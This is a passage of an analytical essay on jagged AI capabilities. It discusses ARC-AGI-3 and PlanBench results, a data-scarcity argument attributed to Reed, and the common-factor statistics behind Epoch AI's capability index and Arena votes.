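A benchmark whose scores rise quickly while its grader stays the same can also help separate the causes. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a top model score of about 0.5% at its release in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

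The games were as easy to grade in March as in September, so verifiability can't explain the change. In between, ARC-AGI-3 became a prominent public target, which fits Karpathy's emphasis on attention. But models also improved at many other things in those six months. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained on similar games, so they can't say how much of the rise came from such training.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The 37-point gap between the two setups is strong evidence for another of Toner's causes. Part of what had looked like a weakness in the model came from how the software managed the model's context. The foundation reasonably treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, but the higher score is more relevant to what the model can do with good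 support.

### Familiar wording and missing records

Planning puzzles can be reworded to look unfamiliar to a model without changing the task. In PlanBench, a model must produce a sequence of actions, such as moves that stack blocks in a given order, and a program can check every step. Stanford HAI reports results from Corrêa and colleagues, who compared language models with LAMA, a conventional program that searches through possible plans. GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 problems and LAMA solved 204. When the researchers scrambled the descriptions to disguise the structure of the problems, LAMA's results stayed the same, but GPT-5's total fell to 152. The solutions and the grader had not changed, so the loss must come from the wording. GPT-5 still solved 42% of the scrambled problems, so its ability did not depend entirely on familiar wording.

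Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, puts more weight on data. He thinks models become good at whatever they can practise, but that most work hasn't left the records they would need. Software is unusual because the text on the internet includes the work itself. For raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group, there are only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

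One of Reed's examples is Dominion, a card game he says Claude isn't very good at, despite plenty of strategy advice on the internet. A program can easily determine who won, so if he is right, Claude lacks practice rather than a possible grader, which agrees with Karpathy.

Reed goes further for business and politics, arguing that simulations can't supply the practice because the relevant facts, such as what customers will choose, don't exist until real people make their choices. If he is right, those abilities can't improve much, and profiles will stay jagged, until developers put models to work throughout the economy. Reed calls his claims bombastic and admits that some are guesses. He also says he has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes, which undervalues the partial transfer found in controlled experiments. But his account explains why models remain weak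 at tasks that a program could already score, which a shortage of graders can't explain.

### One common factor

Reed rejects the idea that models are accumulating a single general ability. Epoch AI's results seem to point the other way, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Statisticians describe such a pattern with a common factor, a single number for each model that predicts its results on every test. If each test's scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

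score = *L* × common factor + part specific to the test.

The loading, *L*, measures how closely a test's scores follow the factor, and *L*² is the share of the variation in those scores that the factor explains. If every test has a loading of 0.8, the factor explains 64% of the variation, and any two tests have a correlation of 0.64.

That would be a strong common factor, but it leaves plenty of room for unevenness. The remaining 36% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.6. A model 1 standard deviation above average on the factor should score about 0.8 standard deviations above average on a typical test, but on roughly one test in six it will score below 0.2, which is barely better than the average model.

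A perfect common factor wouldn't rule out jaggedness either, as these invented scores show.

| | Science test | Clock test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 15 |
| Model C | 80 | 20 |
| People | 65 | 90 |

One factor explains all the variation among the three models, because each step up in science comes with a step up in clock reading. All three are still jagged compared with people, but the factor doesn't capture this because it describes only how models differ from one another, and the rescaling removes any weakness they share. Epoch AI's finding and Toner's are therefore compatible.

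Real scores show both patterns. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Epoch Capabilities Index score rose from 146.2 to 155.1, according to Epoch AI, and the ClockBench score rose from 18.9% to 32.2%, as expected if a common factor affects both. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 8.9% on ClockBench, which is the kind of exception the specific part has to account for.

The factor could have more than one cause. Models may have a general ability that helps with everything. But a developer with more money can also buy more computing, data and environments in every popular domain, which would raise all the scores together even if each ability came from separate practice. Reed's account could therefore also explain the correlations.

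The factor also provides no evidence about abilities that no benchmark measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks for which scores exist, and most of these benchmarks are easy to grade. Research judgment could have a loading of 0.8 or 0.1 on the same factor, and the existing scores would be the same either way. To find out, people would have to grade the research judgment of many models and compare the results with the index.

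Votes on the Arena are the closest thing to such data, since people judge the answers without a grading program. The top firms there in March 2026, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also make the models that lead on benchmarks, which suggests that the factor extends at least to conversation. But the leading models of the top four firms were only 22 points apart, so the first would be expected to beat the fourth in 53% of votes. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that some models rank higher partly because they were adapted to the site. And voters comparing two replies about business strategy can't know which strategy would work.
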